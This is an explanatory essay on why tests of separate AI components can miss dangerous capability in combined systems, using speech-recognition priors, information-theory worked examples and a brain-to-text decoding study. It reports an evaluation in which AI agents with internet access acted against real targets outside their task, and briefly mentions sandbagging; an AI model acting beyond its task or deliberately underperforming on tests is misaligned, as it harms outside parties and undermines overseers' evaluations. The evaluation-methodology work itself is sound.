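# Why tests of separate skills can miss dangerous capability in a combined AI system

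## Component scores, system scores and dangerous-capability tests

*Removing Timing Shortcuts Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text* (Jayalath and Parker Jones, 2026) reports that a neural network that predicted words from brain recordings got 74.3% of them wrong, a language model with no access to the recordings got 73.8% wrong, and the two combined got 36.6% wrong. Tests of the separate parts would have given little reason to expect that result.

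Dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether an AI system could help cause serious harm, for example in cyberattacks or biology, have a version of the same problem. Evaluators often test a narrow skill, or test a model without the software, repeated attempts and human help it would have outside the test. A low score may then reflect the set-up more than the model. Research on decoding speech and text from noisy signals is useful for studying how large that effect can get, because researchers in that field routinely score the parts and the whole separately.

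### What the evaluations are for

Carter Musheno's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the question behind these tests as what a model enables a particular actor to accomplish. On this account, an impressive skill is dangerous only if it weakens some obstacle on a credible path to harm. Which obstacles remain depends on who is using the model, so a novice without a laboratory and a well-equipped organisation can get very different things out of it. Evaluators therefore want to know about a combination of model and user, even when they test the model by itself.

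Developers run these evaluations on their own models, usually before release. Independent evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research also run them, as do government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute. In August 2026, the Trump administration settled the details of voluntary tests of the most advanced American models' hacking abilities, according to Rozen's *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (2026). It had still not published the framework for these tests in September, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Outsiders therefore could not tell whether a score would describe the model alone or the model with an attacker's tools.

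Companies and governments base decisions about releasing models partly on the results of dangerous-capability tests, as Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues note in *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts. Many developers have written "if-then commitments" to tighten security, restrict access and monitor use if a model proves able to give novices meaningful help with, say, a biological weapon. Bengio and colleagues describe an OpenAI framework whose highest tier requires the company to halt further development until safeguards reach a set standard. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a similar voluntary framework. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from a research organisation that studies AI governance, traces California's SB-53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act partly to company frameworks like these.

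Low scores matter most here because they allow a developer to go without the safeguards that high scores trigger. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes current practice in *Frontier Capability Assessments*. In a "bottleneck assessment", experts first identify an ability that a would-be attacker needs to cause serious harm but lacks. Evaluators then test the model for that ability. If the model lacks it too, the developer may conclude that the risk is low enough even without safeguards. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) find that many safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe, rely on the same premise that a model that does not show a capability in testing probably cannot do harm with it.

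Evaluators sometimes test the whole system. The Frontier Model Forum describes "threat simulations" in which people or models work through a safe stand-in for a large part of a harmful scenario from end to end, and it regards these as the most direct measure of risk widely available. They are also slow and expensive, and simulating some scenarios raises legal and safety problems. The UK institute ran into such a problem in 2026 during a cyber test in which it had given AI agents internet access because an attacker would have it. In a small number of runs, the agents acted against real targets outside their task. The institute paused its riskiest cyber tests and, according to *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), could resume most of its evaluation work only around the start of October. Testing a part is cheaper, quicker and safer, which are decent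 reasons to do it, but they have no bearing on whether the part's score predicts anything about the whole system.

### Parts, wholes and how to score them

A component is one part of a system, scored alone, such as the network that reads brain signals or a model that answers questions without tools. A system is the component together with whatever people use it with. Bengio and colleagues define an AI system as one or more models integrated with other parts, such as a chat interface. A wider definition works better for judging danger because repeated attempts and the people using the system also change the output, so it should include both. Bengio and colleagues' definition of capability already comes close to this, since it covers what something can do, and how well, "in specific conditions".

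A prior is what is known about the likely answers before seeing the evidence. For text, it is usually a language model, which assigns probabilities to sequences of words and rates "water" as more likely than "walrus" after "please bring me some". The language model's 73.8% error in the brain study is a prior-only baseline, the score the prior reaches with no evidence from the signal. Without such a baseline, nobody can tell whether a combined system is using the signal or just guessing well from the prior.

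A scaffold is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act. The simplest scaffold gives a model access to a calculator. More elaborate scaffolds let a model run a program, read the error message and try again.

Elicitation is the effort to draw out a model's best performance. The UK institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* counts careful prompts and access to tools among the methods of elicitation. Under-elicitation occurs when a model scores low because of the test set-up rather than its own limits. This can happen even when the set-up has no obvious fault, because many small shortfalls can multiply. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) gives an example in which nine features of a test, such as the prompt, the tools and the time allowed for reasoning, each preserve 95% of what the model could do. Together they would preserve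 about 63%. If each preserved 90%, about 39% would be left. Gringras and Salahshoor caution that such features interact and can make up for one another, so the calculation is an illustration and not an estimate for any real test.

The usual measure in speech and text decoding is the word error rate (WER), which is the number of substituted, inserted and deleted words divided by the number of words in the correct text. For example, if the correct text is the five-word sentence "please bring me some water" and a system produces "please ring me water", it has substituted one word and deleted another, so the WER is 2/5, or 40%. Adding a stray "now" at the end would be an insertion and would raise the WER to 60%. Because insertions count, the WER can exceed 100%, so it is only roughly the percentage of words that are wrong.

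More importantly here, WER depends only on the words in the final output. Suppose two signal readers each rank a list of ninety words, and one always puts the correct word second while the other always puts it last. Both have a WER of 100%. Yet the first has narrowed ninety candidates down to two, and a prior that can tell "water" from "walrus" may be able to pick the right one. The second reader's ranking is in principle nearly as informative, since it could be reversed, but only by someone who knew about the fault. WER doesn't show the information in either ranking that a second component could use. Pass-or-fail tests of AI models have much the same limitation, because they give zero both to an attempt that fails at the last step and to one that never got started.

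### Three questions a test may answer

People read three different questions into a capability score:

- What does the model do as tested?
- What could a capable user get from it?
- What does it do in ordinary use?

A properly run test measures what a model can do under the conditions of that test. Gringras and Salahshoor argue that a claim about a model's capabilities is a claim about one testing configuration if it leaves out how the testers elicited them. They imagine a clinical study that tests a small model with its reasoning mode off and no tools or web search, then reports that language models fail at diagnosis. A newspaper shortens this to "AI fails at clinical diagnosis". The researchers measured a real result, but the newspaper's readers learn a broader claim that is false or at least untested.

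Most dangerous-capability evaluations try to find out what a capable user could get from a model. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* calls these tests maximal capability evaluations. Evaluators run them before the developer adds safety guardrails, and may use any available means, including extra training and scaffolds. The Forum says each test should be tied to a specific kind of attacker, such as someone who has stolen the model but has little computing power to retrain it, rather than to an adversary with unlimited resources. OpenAI's framework, quoted at length in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), similarly calls for tests that approximate what the expected attacker could extract, and treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound. This is difficult because evaluators have to be at least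 as good as the attackers at drawing out a model's capabilities. Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators can probably outdo amateurs, but are much less confident that evaluators can outdo states.

A system's ability to do something does not determine how often it will do it in ordinary use. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) takes up a distinction from earlier work by Shevlane and colleagues between ability and propensity, the tendency to use an ability harmfully. Showing that a system can complete a task reveals little about when it will try, how reliably it will succeed, or whether its deployment setting would allow the harm. Guardrails also affect ordinary use, and evaluators test them separately. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap" in which results before release often seem to overstate how useful a system is in practice, since test tasks are less messy than real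 ones. The same score can therefore overstate a system's everyday usefulness and understate what a determined expert could do with it.

A low component score shows only what the model does as tested. To infer what a capable user could achieve, testers also need an argument that nothing the user might add would change the result, and they rarely have one. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) states that current tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability, and that the worst behaviour testers find is typically only a lower bound on the worst that a model could do. Gaps in testing create uncertainty and give testers a reason to measure untested combinations, but, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out, they do not prove that a hidden capability exists.

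Evaluators can miss a dangerous capability because of what they chose to test, even if the model performs as well as it can. This differs from sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on a test.

### A claim that could turn out to be wrong

Barnett and Thiergart argue that evaluations can never set an upper bound on what a model can do, because there is no principled way to tell whether evaluators have elicited its best performance. They apply this to component skills. A system might be partly competent at several of the skills that make up a dangerous capability, or might narrowly fail all of them, and evaluators would struggle to predict whether it could learn the rest from material supplied during use. The argument seems right as far as it goes, but it is weak as guidance because no result could count against it. However badly a model does, someone can reply that a better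 set-up would have done more, without saying how much more. That is of little use to an evaluator with a fixed budget and a release date.

This section examines the claim that component scores understate how well a combined system performs, by amounts that depend on measurable conditions. The claim would be false if combined systems usually did no better than their best component. It would also be false, or at least lose most of its practical value, if large gains did occur but nothing measurable beforehand distinguished the systems that gained from those that didn't.

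Component scores can mislead in a third way, which is probably the most serious for dangerous-capability tests. The brain reader and the language model both supply evidence about the same word, so one can correct the other. Many harmful tasks instead require a series of steps that must all succeed. If ten steps each work 90% of the time, independently of one another, all ten succeed only about 35% of the time, so the component scores overstate what the system can do. Biology may be an example. CSIS cites one study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol, compared with people who had only the internet. It also cites a separate trial with 153 participants in which AI made no significant difference to completing multistage work at the bench. The trial used models from mid-2025, so it doesn't establish what current ones would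 do. Still, whether component scores overstate or understate a system's abilities seems to depend on how the parts fit together, so that has to be one of the conditions tests measure.

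## How a prior and uncertain evidence combine

The mathematics for combining a brain reader's evidence with a language model's expectations comes from work on telegraph and telephone lines. *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (Shannon, 1948) describes the noisy-channel model, in which a sender picks one message from a set, a channel corrupts it at random, and a receiver has to infer the original message from what arrives. Speech researchers adopted the model in the 1970s.

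### Accuracy is not information

Shannon measured information in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. To find how much information gets through a noisy line, he took the amount sent and subtracted the "equivocation", the receiver's average remaining uncertainty about the message after seeing the signal. Suppose a line carries 1,000 random binary digits a second and noise flips one in every hundred. The equivocation is about 81 bits a second, so 919 bits a second get through. That is less than the 990 digits that arrive correct, because the receiver doesn't know which ten are wrong. If noise replaced every digit with the result of a coin toss, half would still arrive correct, but no information would get through.

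Shannon used the word "noise" only for changes that vary from one transmission to the next. He called predictable changes "distortion". A receiver who knows about a distortion can often reverse it, as with the signal reader that always ranks the correct word last.

A sender can make errors rarer by repeating the message, but each repetition slows the rate at which information gets through. Shannon proved that a sender can make errors as rare as anyone likes without the rate falling toward zero. Every noisy channel has a maximum rate, called its capacity, and at any rate below it a suitable code can achieve this. Above capacity, some uncertainty about the message always remains. Such a code uses only some of the signals that the channel could carry, chosen to be different enough that noise seldom turns one into another.

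English works a bit like such a code by accident. Most strings of letters aren't English, and Shannon estimated that the structure of the language fixes roughly half of what people write. Telegraph companies could have removed this redundancy and saved about half the transmission time, but they mostly left it in, so a reader could restore many garbled letters from context. Redundancy in the source, Shannon wrote, "will usually help if it is utilized at the receiving point". A test of a signal reader's raw output leaves the redundancy unused, which is easy to overlook when scoring a component.

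### From telegraph lines to speech

To use the redundancy, a receiver needs some description of the language. Shannon made a few by hand. He opened a book at random, noted a word, looked for the same word on another page and wrote down the word that followed. One result began "the head and in frontal attack on an English writer". He stopped at pairs of words because longer sequences would have taken an enormous amount of labour.

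By the 1970s computers could do the counting. *Speech Recognition* (2013), a handbook chapter, credits the statistical approach to speech to James Baker and to teams at IBM and AT&T, who developed it in the 1970s and 1980s. Frederick Jelinek led the IBM team from 1972. He and his colleague Lalit Bahl had both written doctoral theses in information theory, and Jelinek recalls in *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT* (2009) that they immediately modeled speech recognition as a noisy channel, with words as the input and sound as the output. Most groups in a parallel American government project were matching speech against stored templates and writing rules by hand. Jelinek thought the best system from that project was clearly Baker's, which was statistical. *A Maximum Likelihood Approach to Continuous Speech Recognition* (Bahl, Jelinek and Mercer, 1983) stated the whole task in Shannon's terms,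 as a decoding problem.

IBM began with sentences from an artificial grammar, such as "Some matters rejected the radio during the capitol". The researchers had written the grammar, so they knew the prior probability of each sentence exactly. Around 1978 they moved to real office correspondence with a vocabulary of 5,000 words and had to estimate the prior from text. They settled on trigrams, which predict each word from the two before it.

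Many valid three-word sequences never occurred in the training text, so plain counting gave them a probability of zero. A recogniser using those counts was bound to make a mistake whenever a speaker said one of them, however clear the audio, because no evidence can outweigh a prior of zero. Jelinek's group got round this by blending the three-word counts with two-word and one-word counts. In 1987 they applied the same model to translation, treating a French sentence as an English one that had been garbled in transmission.

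### The decoding rule

Write W for a possible message, such as a sentence, and E for the evidence, such as a recording. The decoder is the procedure that searches for the best W. Maas (2022), in *Lecture 8*, derives the rule it should follow in a few steps:

1. The decoder should pick the W with the highest P(W | E), the probability of the message given the evidence.
2. Bayes' theorem says that P(W | E) = P(E | W) × P(W) / P(E).
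3. P(E), the overall probability of the evidence, is the same for every candidate message. It cannot affect which one wins, so the decoder can drop it.
4. The decoder therefore picks the W with the highest P(E | W) × P(W).

P(E | W) measures how well a message would explain the evidence. In speech recognition, the acoustic model supplies P(E | W) and the language model supplies the prior, P(W). If both are correct, the rule gives the best possible chance of getting the whole message right.

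Splitting the problem this way lets someone build a much better prior without collecting new recordings or getting help from whoever built the acoustic model. Estimating P(E | W) takes expensive transcribed recordings, but estimating P(W) takes only text.

A Columbia University lecture gives the classic example of what the prior contributes. "It is easy to recognize speech" and "it is easy to wreck a nice peach" sound almost the same, so P(E | W) is nearly equal for both, and the choice between them depends mostly on the prior. For true homophones such as "our" and "hour", the choice depends entirely on the prior.

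*Semi-Supervised Speech Recognition via Local Prior Matching* (Hsu, Lee and colleagues, 2020) shows the same thing with a real recogniser. The speaker had said "she walked very fast after she left the house", but the recogniser's first guess was "she looked very thought after she left the house". A language model, used as the prior without access to the recording, rated the true sentence as far more likely, with a log probability of −34.1 against −47.6 for the guess (closer to zero means more likely). But the true sentence was not among the recogniser's top four guesses. A decoder that used the prior to choose among those four would have picked "she looked very fat after she left the house", which is better English than the first guess but still wrong.

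A decoder can rarely check every possible message. With a 5,000-word vocabulary, there are about three billion billion five-word strings. Decoders therefore build sentences piece by piece and discard unpromising partial sentences along the way. They usually do this with some version of the Viterbi algorithm, which keeps only the best path to each intermediate point. Jelinek's group chose a modified version even though they knew it would sometimes miss the best answer.

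### Why the prior gets a weight

Multiplying many small probabilities produces numbers too small for a computer to handle comfortably, so decoders add logarithms instead. They also put a weight on the prior, usually written λ:

score(W) = log P(E | W) + λ × log P(W)

With λ = 1, this is the rule above. With λ = 0, the decoder ignores the prior, and with a very large λ it almost ignores the evidence. A weight of 1 would be right if both probabilities were correct, but in practice it usually works badly, according to *Scaling Acoustic and Language Model Probabilities in a CSR System* (2004), and speech engineers get their best results with some other value. They often also add a penalty or bonus for each word, to stop the decoder from favouring sentences that are too short or too long.

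A speech recogniser of this kind cuts speech into slices of about a hundredth of a second and treats each slice as independent evidence, given the underlying sound. Neighbouring slices are nearly identical, so the recogniser counts much the same evidence repeatedly, and its acoustic scores become far too confident. A large weight on the language model, which supplies the prior, partly corrects for this. In a discussion on Language Log's *High-entropy speech recognition, automatic and otherwise*, the speech researcher Vincent Vanhoucke put typical weights at 12 to 16 and remarked that engineers "trust" the language model that many times more than the acoustic model. That reading is only partly right, because some of the weight offsets the repeated counting.

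Suppose, as a made-up example, that the audio favours sentence A over sentence B by 2 to 1, and the prior favours B by 20 to 1. The combined odds should favour B by 10 to 1. If the recogniser counts the same audio ten times, the audio odds become 2¹⁰, or 1,024, to 1 for A, and the combined odds favour A by about 51 to 1. Setting λ to 10 counts the prior ten times too, so B ranks first again. The resulting odds are far too high, but the decoder uses only the order of the candidates.

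The prior can be wrong too. A language model trained on newspapers will be overconfident about how people talk to their doctors, so a smaller weight may work better there. Changing either the acoustic model or the language model can therefore shift the best weight. Vanhoucke had seen better acoustic models lower it by about 2. Variani, Riley and colleagues found that the choice of weights still mattered when both the recogniser and the language model were neural networks. Researchers who decode brain signals tune the same weight.

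### A five-letter example

We can calculate the whole effect for a simple hypothetical device that reads five-letter words one letter at a time. It gets each letter right 60% of the time. When it is wrong, it is equally likely to report any of the other 25 letters, so each particular wrong letter has a probability of 0.4/25, or 1.6%. It gets all five letters of a word right 0.6⁵ = 7.8% of the time.

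Now suppose the word must come from a known list of 1,000 strings, each equally likely and made of random letters. The prior is the same for every string on the list and zero for everything else, so its weight makes no difference. The decoding rule is then to pick the string on the list that agrees with the reading in the most positions, breaking ties at random.

How well this works depends on how many letters the device got right. Suppose it got three right. A wrong string from the list matches the reading at any one position with probability 1/26. It matches at exactly three positions, and so ties with the right answer, with probability 10 × (1/26)³ × (25/26)², or about 0.00053. It matches at four or five, and so beats the right answer, with probability about 0.00001. These probabilities are tiny, but they apply to each of the 999 wrong strings.

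Let a be the chance that one wrong string ties, b the chance that it falls short, and N the length of the list. The decoder then picks the right string with probability [(a + b)ᴺ − bᴺ] / (N × a). For three correct letters and a list of 1,000, this comes to (0.989 − 0.585) / 0.526, or 77%. The same calculation for the other cases gives this table:

| Letters read correctly | How often this happens | Right word, list of 1,000 | Right word, list of 100 |
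|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7.8% | about 100% | about 100% |
| 4 | 25.9% | 99.5% | 99.9% |
| 3 | 34.6% | 77.0% | 97.3% |
| 2 | 23.0% | 4.4% | 52.9% |
| 1 | 7.7% | about 0% | 1.5% |
| 0 | 1.0% | about 0% | about 0% |
| **Overall** | | **61.2%** | **79.6%** |

The overall figures are averages of each column, weighted by how often each case occurs. For the longer list the contributions are 7.8, 25.8, 26.6 and 1.0 percentage points, which add up to 61.2. As a check, the share would be about 54% if the decoder lost every tie and 81% if it won every tie, so random tie-breaking should give a figure between those two.

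Guessing a word from the list alone would be right 0.1% of the time with 1,000 strings and 1% with 100. The device alone is right 7.8% of the time. Together they are right 61% of the time with the longer list and 80% with the shorter one. Almost all of the gain comes from readings with one or two wrong letters, which a whole-word test counts as failures.

A list of real words would improve accuracy less than a list of random strings, because real words resemble one another. On the random list, there is only about a 1% chance that any of the 999 other strings differs from a given string in just one letter. English has "water", "later", "cater" and "hater", which differ only in the first letter. Suppose that the true word is "water" and the only other word on the list is "later". The device reads the first letter as "w" 60% of the time and as "l" 1.6% of the time. In the remaining 38.4% of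 cases it reads some other letter, and the decoder has to choose between the two words at random. The decoder is right 79% of the time, so a single close neighbour lowers accuracy about as much as 99 random strings. Adding "cater" and "hater" lowers it to 69%.

Real words are easier to decode than the example suggests, because some are far more common than others and the surrounding sentence usually rules out most of a word's neighbours. Shannon thought that over longer stretches, meaningful English sequences were spread out almost as well as a random selection. A decoder that reads whole sentences can therefore recover some of what it loses on single words.

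### The same example in bits

Before the device reads a letter from one of the random strings, all 26 letters are equally likely, so the uncertainty is log₂ 26 = 4.70 bits. After the reading, −0.6 × log₂ 0.6 − 0.4 × log₂ 0.016 = 2.83 bits remain, because the reported letter might be wrong. The reading therefore supplies 1.87 bits, which is also the capacity of this channel by Shannon's formula. Five letters supply about 9.4 bits.

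Identifying a five-letter string with no list of candidates would take 5 × 4.70 = 23.5 bits, far more than the 9.4 bits the device supplies. A list of 1,000 candidates cuts the requirement to log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits, and a list of 100 cuts it to 6.6. The device supplies the same amount of information in every case, but a narrower prior leaves less uncertainty to resolve.

On this account, identifying a word from the longer list takes slightly more information than the device can supply, and identifying one from the shorter list takes comfortably less. Yet the decoder is right 61% of the time with the longer list and wrong 20% of the time with the shorter one, because 9.4 bits is an average and five letters are too few for chance errors to even out. Each correct letter adds about 4.0 bits of evidence for the true word, and each wrong one takes away about 1.3. A reading with four correct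 letters therefore supplies 14.6 bits, which is plenty for either list, while a reading with two supplies only 4.1.

Longer strings would make the averages more reliable. The list of 100 requires 1.3 bits per letter, which is below the channel's capacity of 1.87. Shannon's theorem implies that if the strings grew longer and the list grew enough to keep that rate at 1.3, errors would nearly disappear. The list of 1,000 requires 2.0 bits per letter, which is above capacity, so longer strings at that rate would not eliminate the errors. A small change in the prior can therefore determine whether more evidence of the same quality will ever be enough.

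### One acoustic model with four priors

Chin-Hui Lee and I-Fan Chen ran nearly this experiment on real speech, and Language Log published the results in 2013. They changed only the language model and kept the acoustic model and the training and test recordings the same. The test sentences came from the *Wall Street Journal* and used only its 5,000 most common words.

| Language model | Perplexity | Bits per word | Word error rate |
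|---|---|---|---|
| Three-word | 58 | 5.87 | 5.1% |
| Two-word | 110 | 6.78 | 7.4% |
| One-word | 742 | 9.53 | 32.8% |
| None | 4,987 | 12.28 | 69.2% |

Perplexity is the number of equally likely words that would leave the same uncertainty about the next word, and its base-2 logarithm is that uncertainty in bits. Without a language model, the audio must supply all 12.3 bits needed to identify each word from about 5,000. The three-word model supplies about 6.4 of those bits, so the audio must supply only the other 5.9. A good prior reduced one acoustic model's errors from more than two-thirds of the words to about one in twenty.

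The extreme rows deserve some caution. Lee and Chen fixed the weight on the prior at 15, which was best for the two-word and three-word models, but a weight of 14 lowered the one-word model's error from 32.8% to 31.05%. Rogier van Dalen, a commenter on the post, cautioned against taking the 69.2% figure too literally, because without a language model the system has to choose between "do" and "due" more or less at random, and the penalty for each extra word also needs retuning. He was probably right, but neither problem comes close to explaining a gap between 69% and 5%, and the drop from 32.8% to 7.4% doesn't depend on the bottom row.

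Language Log notes that the four results fall close to a straight line when the logarithm of the odds of a word error is plotted against the bits of uncertainty. If this held in general, an evaluator could measure a prior and predict the system's score. A commenter's rule of thumb, in which error grows with the square root of perplexity, fits the same four points about as well. But for a vocabulary of 26,000 equally likely words, the straight line predicts 90.5% errors and the square-root rule predicts 163%. Four points can support interpolation between them, but not much more. *Language Modeling in the Era of Abundant Data* (Chelba, 2017) reports a similar pattern over a narrower range. Word error closely followed perplexity as language models grew, with vocabulary and training text held constant.

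Lee took his results as a criticism of the field, because good language models had made recognisers look better at recognising sounds than they were. In a 1978 experiment, people identified isolated words from a vocabulary of 26,000, with no help from context, and had an error rate of just 2.3%. Language Log took this as evidence of how well people can do without a strong prior. It acknowledged that the comparison with the 90.5% prediction is unfair to the machine, since isolated words are easier than running speech. Lee's point that a good system score can hide a weak component doesn't depend on that comparison. A bad score on one component can also hide how good the whole system is.

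Earlier work on SPHINX, a speech recogniser from Carnegie Mellon University, shows how the prior also changes the apparent size of an improvement. *An overview of the SPHINX speech recognition system* (Lee, Hon and Reddy, 1990) reports tests on a 997-word task. SPHINX got 71% of words right without a grammar (any word could follow any other), 94% with a grammar of perplexity 60, and 96% with one of perplexity 20. *The SPHINX speech recognition system* (Lee, Hon and colleagues, 1989) reports on a version with further acoustic refinements, including a model of how neighbouring words run together. That version got 82% without a grammar and 96% with the grammar of perplexity 60. Going by these figures, the refinements added eleven percentage points without a grammar and two with the grammar of perplexity 60.

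The scores without a grammar are somewhat inflated. The Linguistic Data Consortium notes that in Lee's dissertation on SPHINX, confusing two homophones counted as correct without a language model but as an error with one. If the published figures follow the same convention, they understate how much the grammar helped.

### Adding a prior to a finished product

Lee and Chen could change the inside of their recogniser. Someone who buys or borrows a system often can't, but may still be able to add a prior afterwards. Ringger and Allen tried this with Sphinx-II, a successor to SPHINX, in their 1996 paper *A Fertility Channel Model for Post-Correction of Continuous Speech Recognition*. Sphinx-II's models came from recordings of people booking flights, but Ringger and Allen used it on people planning train routes. It got only 58.7% of the words right.

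They left the recogniser unchanged and treated it as part of the noisy channel, so the speaker's words go in and the recogniser's mistaken transcript comes out. They compared transcripts with what people had said to learn which mistakes the recogniser tended to make, such as turning "Toledo" into "to leave". They combined this with a simple two-word language model of conversations about trains. The resulting corrector reduced word errors by up to 14.9%, from about 41% of words to about 35%.

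That is a modest gain next to Lee and Chen's, and much of the difference is probably because the corrector received only the recogniser's final choice of words, without the audio or the runner-up guesses. The same training text helped more in the recogniser's own language model than in the corrector. But even after Ringger and Allen had used it there, adding the corrector cut the remaining errors by up to 24.0%. Someone with access only to a system's finished output can therefore improve on its score, though probably by less than someone who can see its intermediate scores.

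### What has to accompany a component score

Another version of the five-letter device shows how little we can conclude from an accuracy figure alone. Suppose this device also reads 60% of letters correctly, but the alphabet is divided into 13 pairs, and whenever the device misreads a letter, it reports the other letter in the pair. It still reads 7.8% of whole words correctly, and a decoder that only counts matching letters still finds the right string on the list of 1,000 about 61% of the time.

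A decoder that uses the pairs does much better and is right more than 99% of the time. At each position it rules out every letter except the reported one and its partner. A random string fits all five positions with probability (2/26)⁵, or about one in 371,000, so there is hardly ever a second candidate. This decoder's device supplies 3.7 bits per letter, compared with 1.87 for the other device, although the two devices score the same on letters and on whole words.

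A system whose component has 60% letter accuracy can therefore be right 8%, 61%, 80% or over 99% of the time. Calculating the system's score from the component's score also requires knowing the prior and the decoder, as well as the pattern of errors if the component's score is only an accuracy figure.

Evaluators can make such a score more useful with little extra work by keeping the component's ranked alternatives, its probability for each, and a record of which answers it confuses with which others. Someone with a better prior could then recalculate the system's score without rerunning the component.

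## What a language model adds to a weak signal reader

The brain reader that got 74.3% of its words wrong is part of SimpleB2T ("B2T" is short for "brain-to-text"), a system Jayalath and Parker Jones published in September 2026. They scored the brain reader and the language model separately, then together, and then together with one setting changed at a time. Their results show how much each part could do alone and how much depended on how they were joined.

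### How SimpleB2T reads a sentence

SimpleB2T uses magnetoencephalography (MEG) recordings of one person, who listened to audiobooks, podcasts and spoken sentences for more than 80 hours. An MEG scanner measures the weak magnetic fields that brain activity produces outside the head. Jayalath and Parker Jones trained a neural network on about 66 hours of these recordings and kept about 15 hours for the final test.

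For each word, the network receives three seconds of signal from 306 sensors, starting when the word began. It turns the signal into a list of 1,024 numbers, and training moves these closer to the numbers that the language model T5 uses to represent the same word. The system then compares the network's output with T5's numbers for each of 92 words and converts the similarities into probabilities. The network handles each word separately because an earlier design that read whole sentences at once could rely mostly on the timing of the words rather than the brain signal.

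The main test uses 100 "core" sentences that a hospital patient might need, such as "Can you open the window?" and "I would like some water." Jayalath and Parker Jones assembled each sentence from separate recordings of the listener hearing its words, so "open" might come from a Sherlock Holmes story and "window" from a podcast. The listener never heard the full sentences. In the main version, each word has five recordings from different moments. The system averages the network's outputs for the five recordings and gives the average more weight when the outputs agree.

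The prior comes from Qwen3-8B, a language model that the researchers used without further training. They prompted it with the context that a patient is making a short request to hospital staff. The decoder builds a sentence from left to right. At each step it adds the brain reader's score for each possible word to half the language model's log probability for that word, then keeps the fifty best partial sentences. It receives the sentence's word count in advance.

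### Why two poor parts can work well together

Random guessing among 92 words would be right about 1% of the time. A brain reader that is right about a quarter of the time is clearly detecting some signal, but its output is too inaccurate to use as a message. The language model alone was about as inaccurate. Combining them halved the errors, and 26% of the sentences were entirely correct, compared with 2% for the language model alone. The advantage disappeared when Jayalath and Parker Jones replaced the recordings with noise or shuffled the network's outputs among the words, so it depended on the brain signal.

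The language model's 73.8% is an odd baseline because, with no signal and a fixed prompt, the model produces only one sentence for each sentence length, whatever the patient is supposed to be asking for. Its score depends on how many test sentences happen to resemble that one. Of the 100 core sentences, 68 begin with "Can you". None of the 100 sentences in a second, "expanded" set do, and the language model alone got 91.8% of the words in that set wrong. This difference probably explains much of the gap between the two scores. Combined with the brain reader, the same model brought the error on the expanded set down to 44.8%. So a language model's best single guess can be nearly worthless even when its ranking of the other candidates is very useful.

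On the core sentences, the brain reader and the language model each got about 26% of words right, counted position by position. Their correct answers could cover at most 52% of the words, if they never got the same word right. The combined system got about 63% right. So at least one word in ten was one that the combined system got right and neither part had chosen on its own. A system that only picked between the two parts' answers could not have found those words.

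A made-up example shows how that can happen. Suppose the true sentence is "Can you wash my face?" and the decoder has reached the third word. The language model gives "help" a probability of 40%, "wash" 5% and "with" 0.01%. The brain reader gives "with" 30%, "wash" 20% and "help" 1%. Alone, the language model would pick "help" and the brain reader would pick "with". Multiplying the two probabilities for each word gives 1% for "wash", 0.4% for "help" and 0.003% for "with", so the combined system picks "wash". Giving the language model half weight, as SimpleB2T does, increases the lead of "wash" over "help".

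Real brain readers produce evidence of this kind. *Technical Report MEG2text* (2026) describes a network that ranks fifty candidate words using recordings from the same public dataset. Some words scored higher when the listener had heard them than when the listener had heard something else, but they never reached the top ten because competing words scored higher still.

Jayalath and Parker Jones broke SimpleB2T's results down by part of speech and found that the brain evidence tended to help with verbs, while the language model contributed strongly to function words such as "the" and "to". This makes sense because English grammar leaves few options for the word between "open" and "door", so a language model can fill it in without a signal. But after "Can you", the core sentences continue with "help", "come", "wash", "open", "tell" and several other verbs. Nobody can tell from English alone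 which of them a particular patient wants, so even weak evidence from the brain is valuable there.

Across the 92 words, the best guide to the combined system's accuracy was how predictable a word was in its context, as measured by the language model. The correlation was 0.42, which leaves most of the variation unexplained. How different a word sounded from the others and how often it occurred in the training data made almost no difference.

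### How much depends on the settings

Jayalath and Parker Jones chose the main settings using 50 separate development sentences and then ran the 100 core sentences. They also report what happened to the score with other settings:

| Version of SimpleB2T | Word error rate |
|---|---|
| Main version | 36.6% |
| Weight on the language model: 0 | 74.3% |
| Weight on the language model: 0.25 | 40.8% |
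| Weight on the language model: 1 | 47.7% |
| Weight on the language model: 2 | 59.7% |
| Generic prompt | 55.2% |
| One recording per word | 65.6% |
| No extra weight when recordings agree | 49.3% |
| Search keeps one partial sentence | 67.7% |

Every version with both parts does better than either part alone, but the gain ranges from about 6 to 37 percentage points. An evaluator who tried the combination once, with a careless search, would have got 67.7% and might reasonably have concluded that the language model added little.

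The decoder works best with an intermediate weight on the language model. At a weight of 2, it too often overrides correct evidence about what this patient said in favor of sentences that patients commonly say. The best weight falls as the evidence improves. On the development sentences, it was 1.5 with one recording per word, 1 with two, and 0.5 with three or more.

*Integrating Language Models into Listened and Imagined Speech Decoding from MEG* (Maghsoudi, Kankanala and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in recordings of 13 trained musicians, who either listened to two poems or imagined them. Without a language model, the brain reader identified 14% of the words that people heard and 7% of those they imagined. An intermediate weight on the language model worked best in both cases, but the best weight was higher for imagined speech, where the signal was weaker. The language model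 also brought a larger relative improvement for imagined speech, but the lower starting score there makes any given gain look larger in relative terms, a problem that doesn't affect the comparison of best weights.

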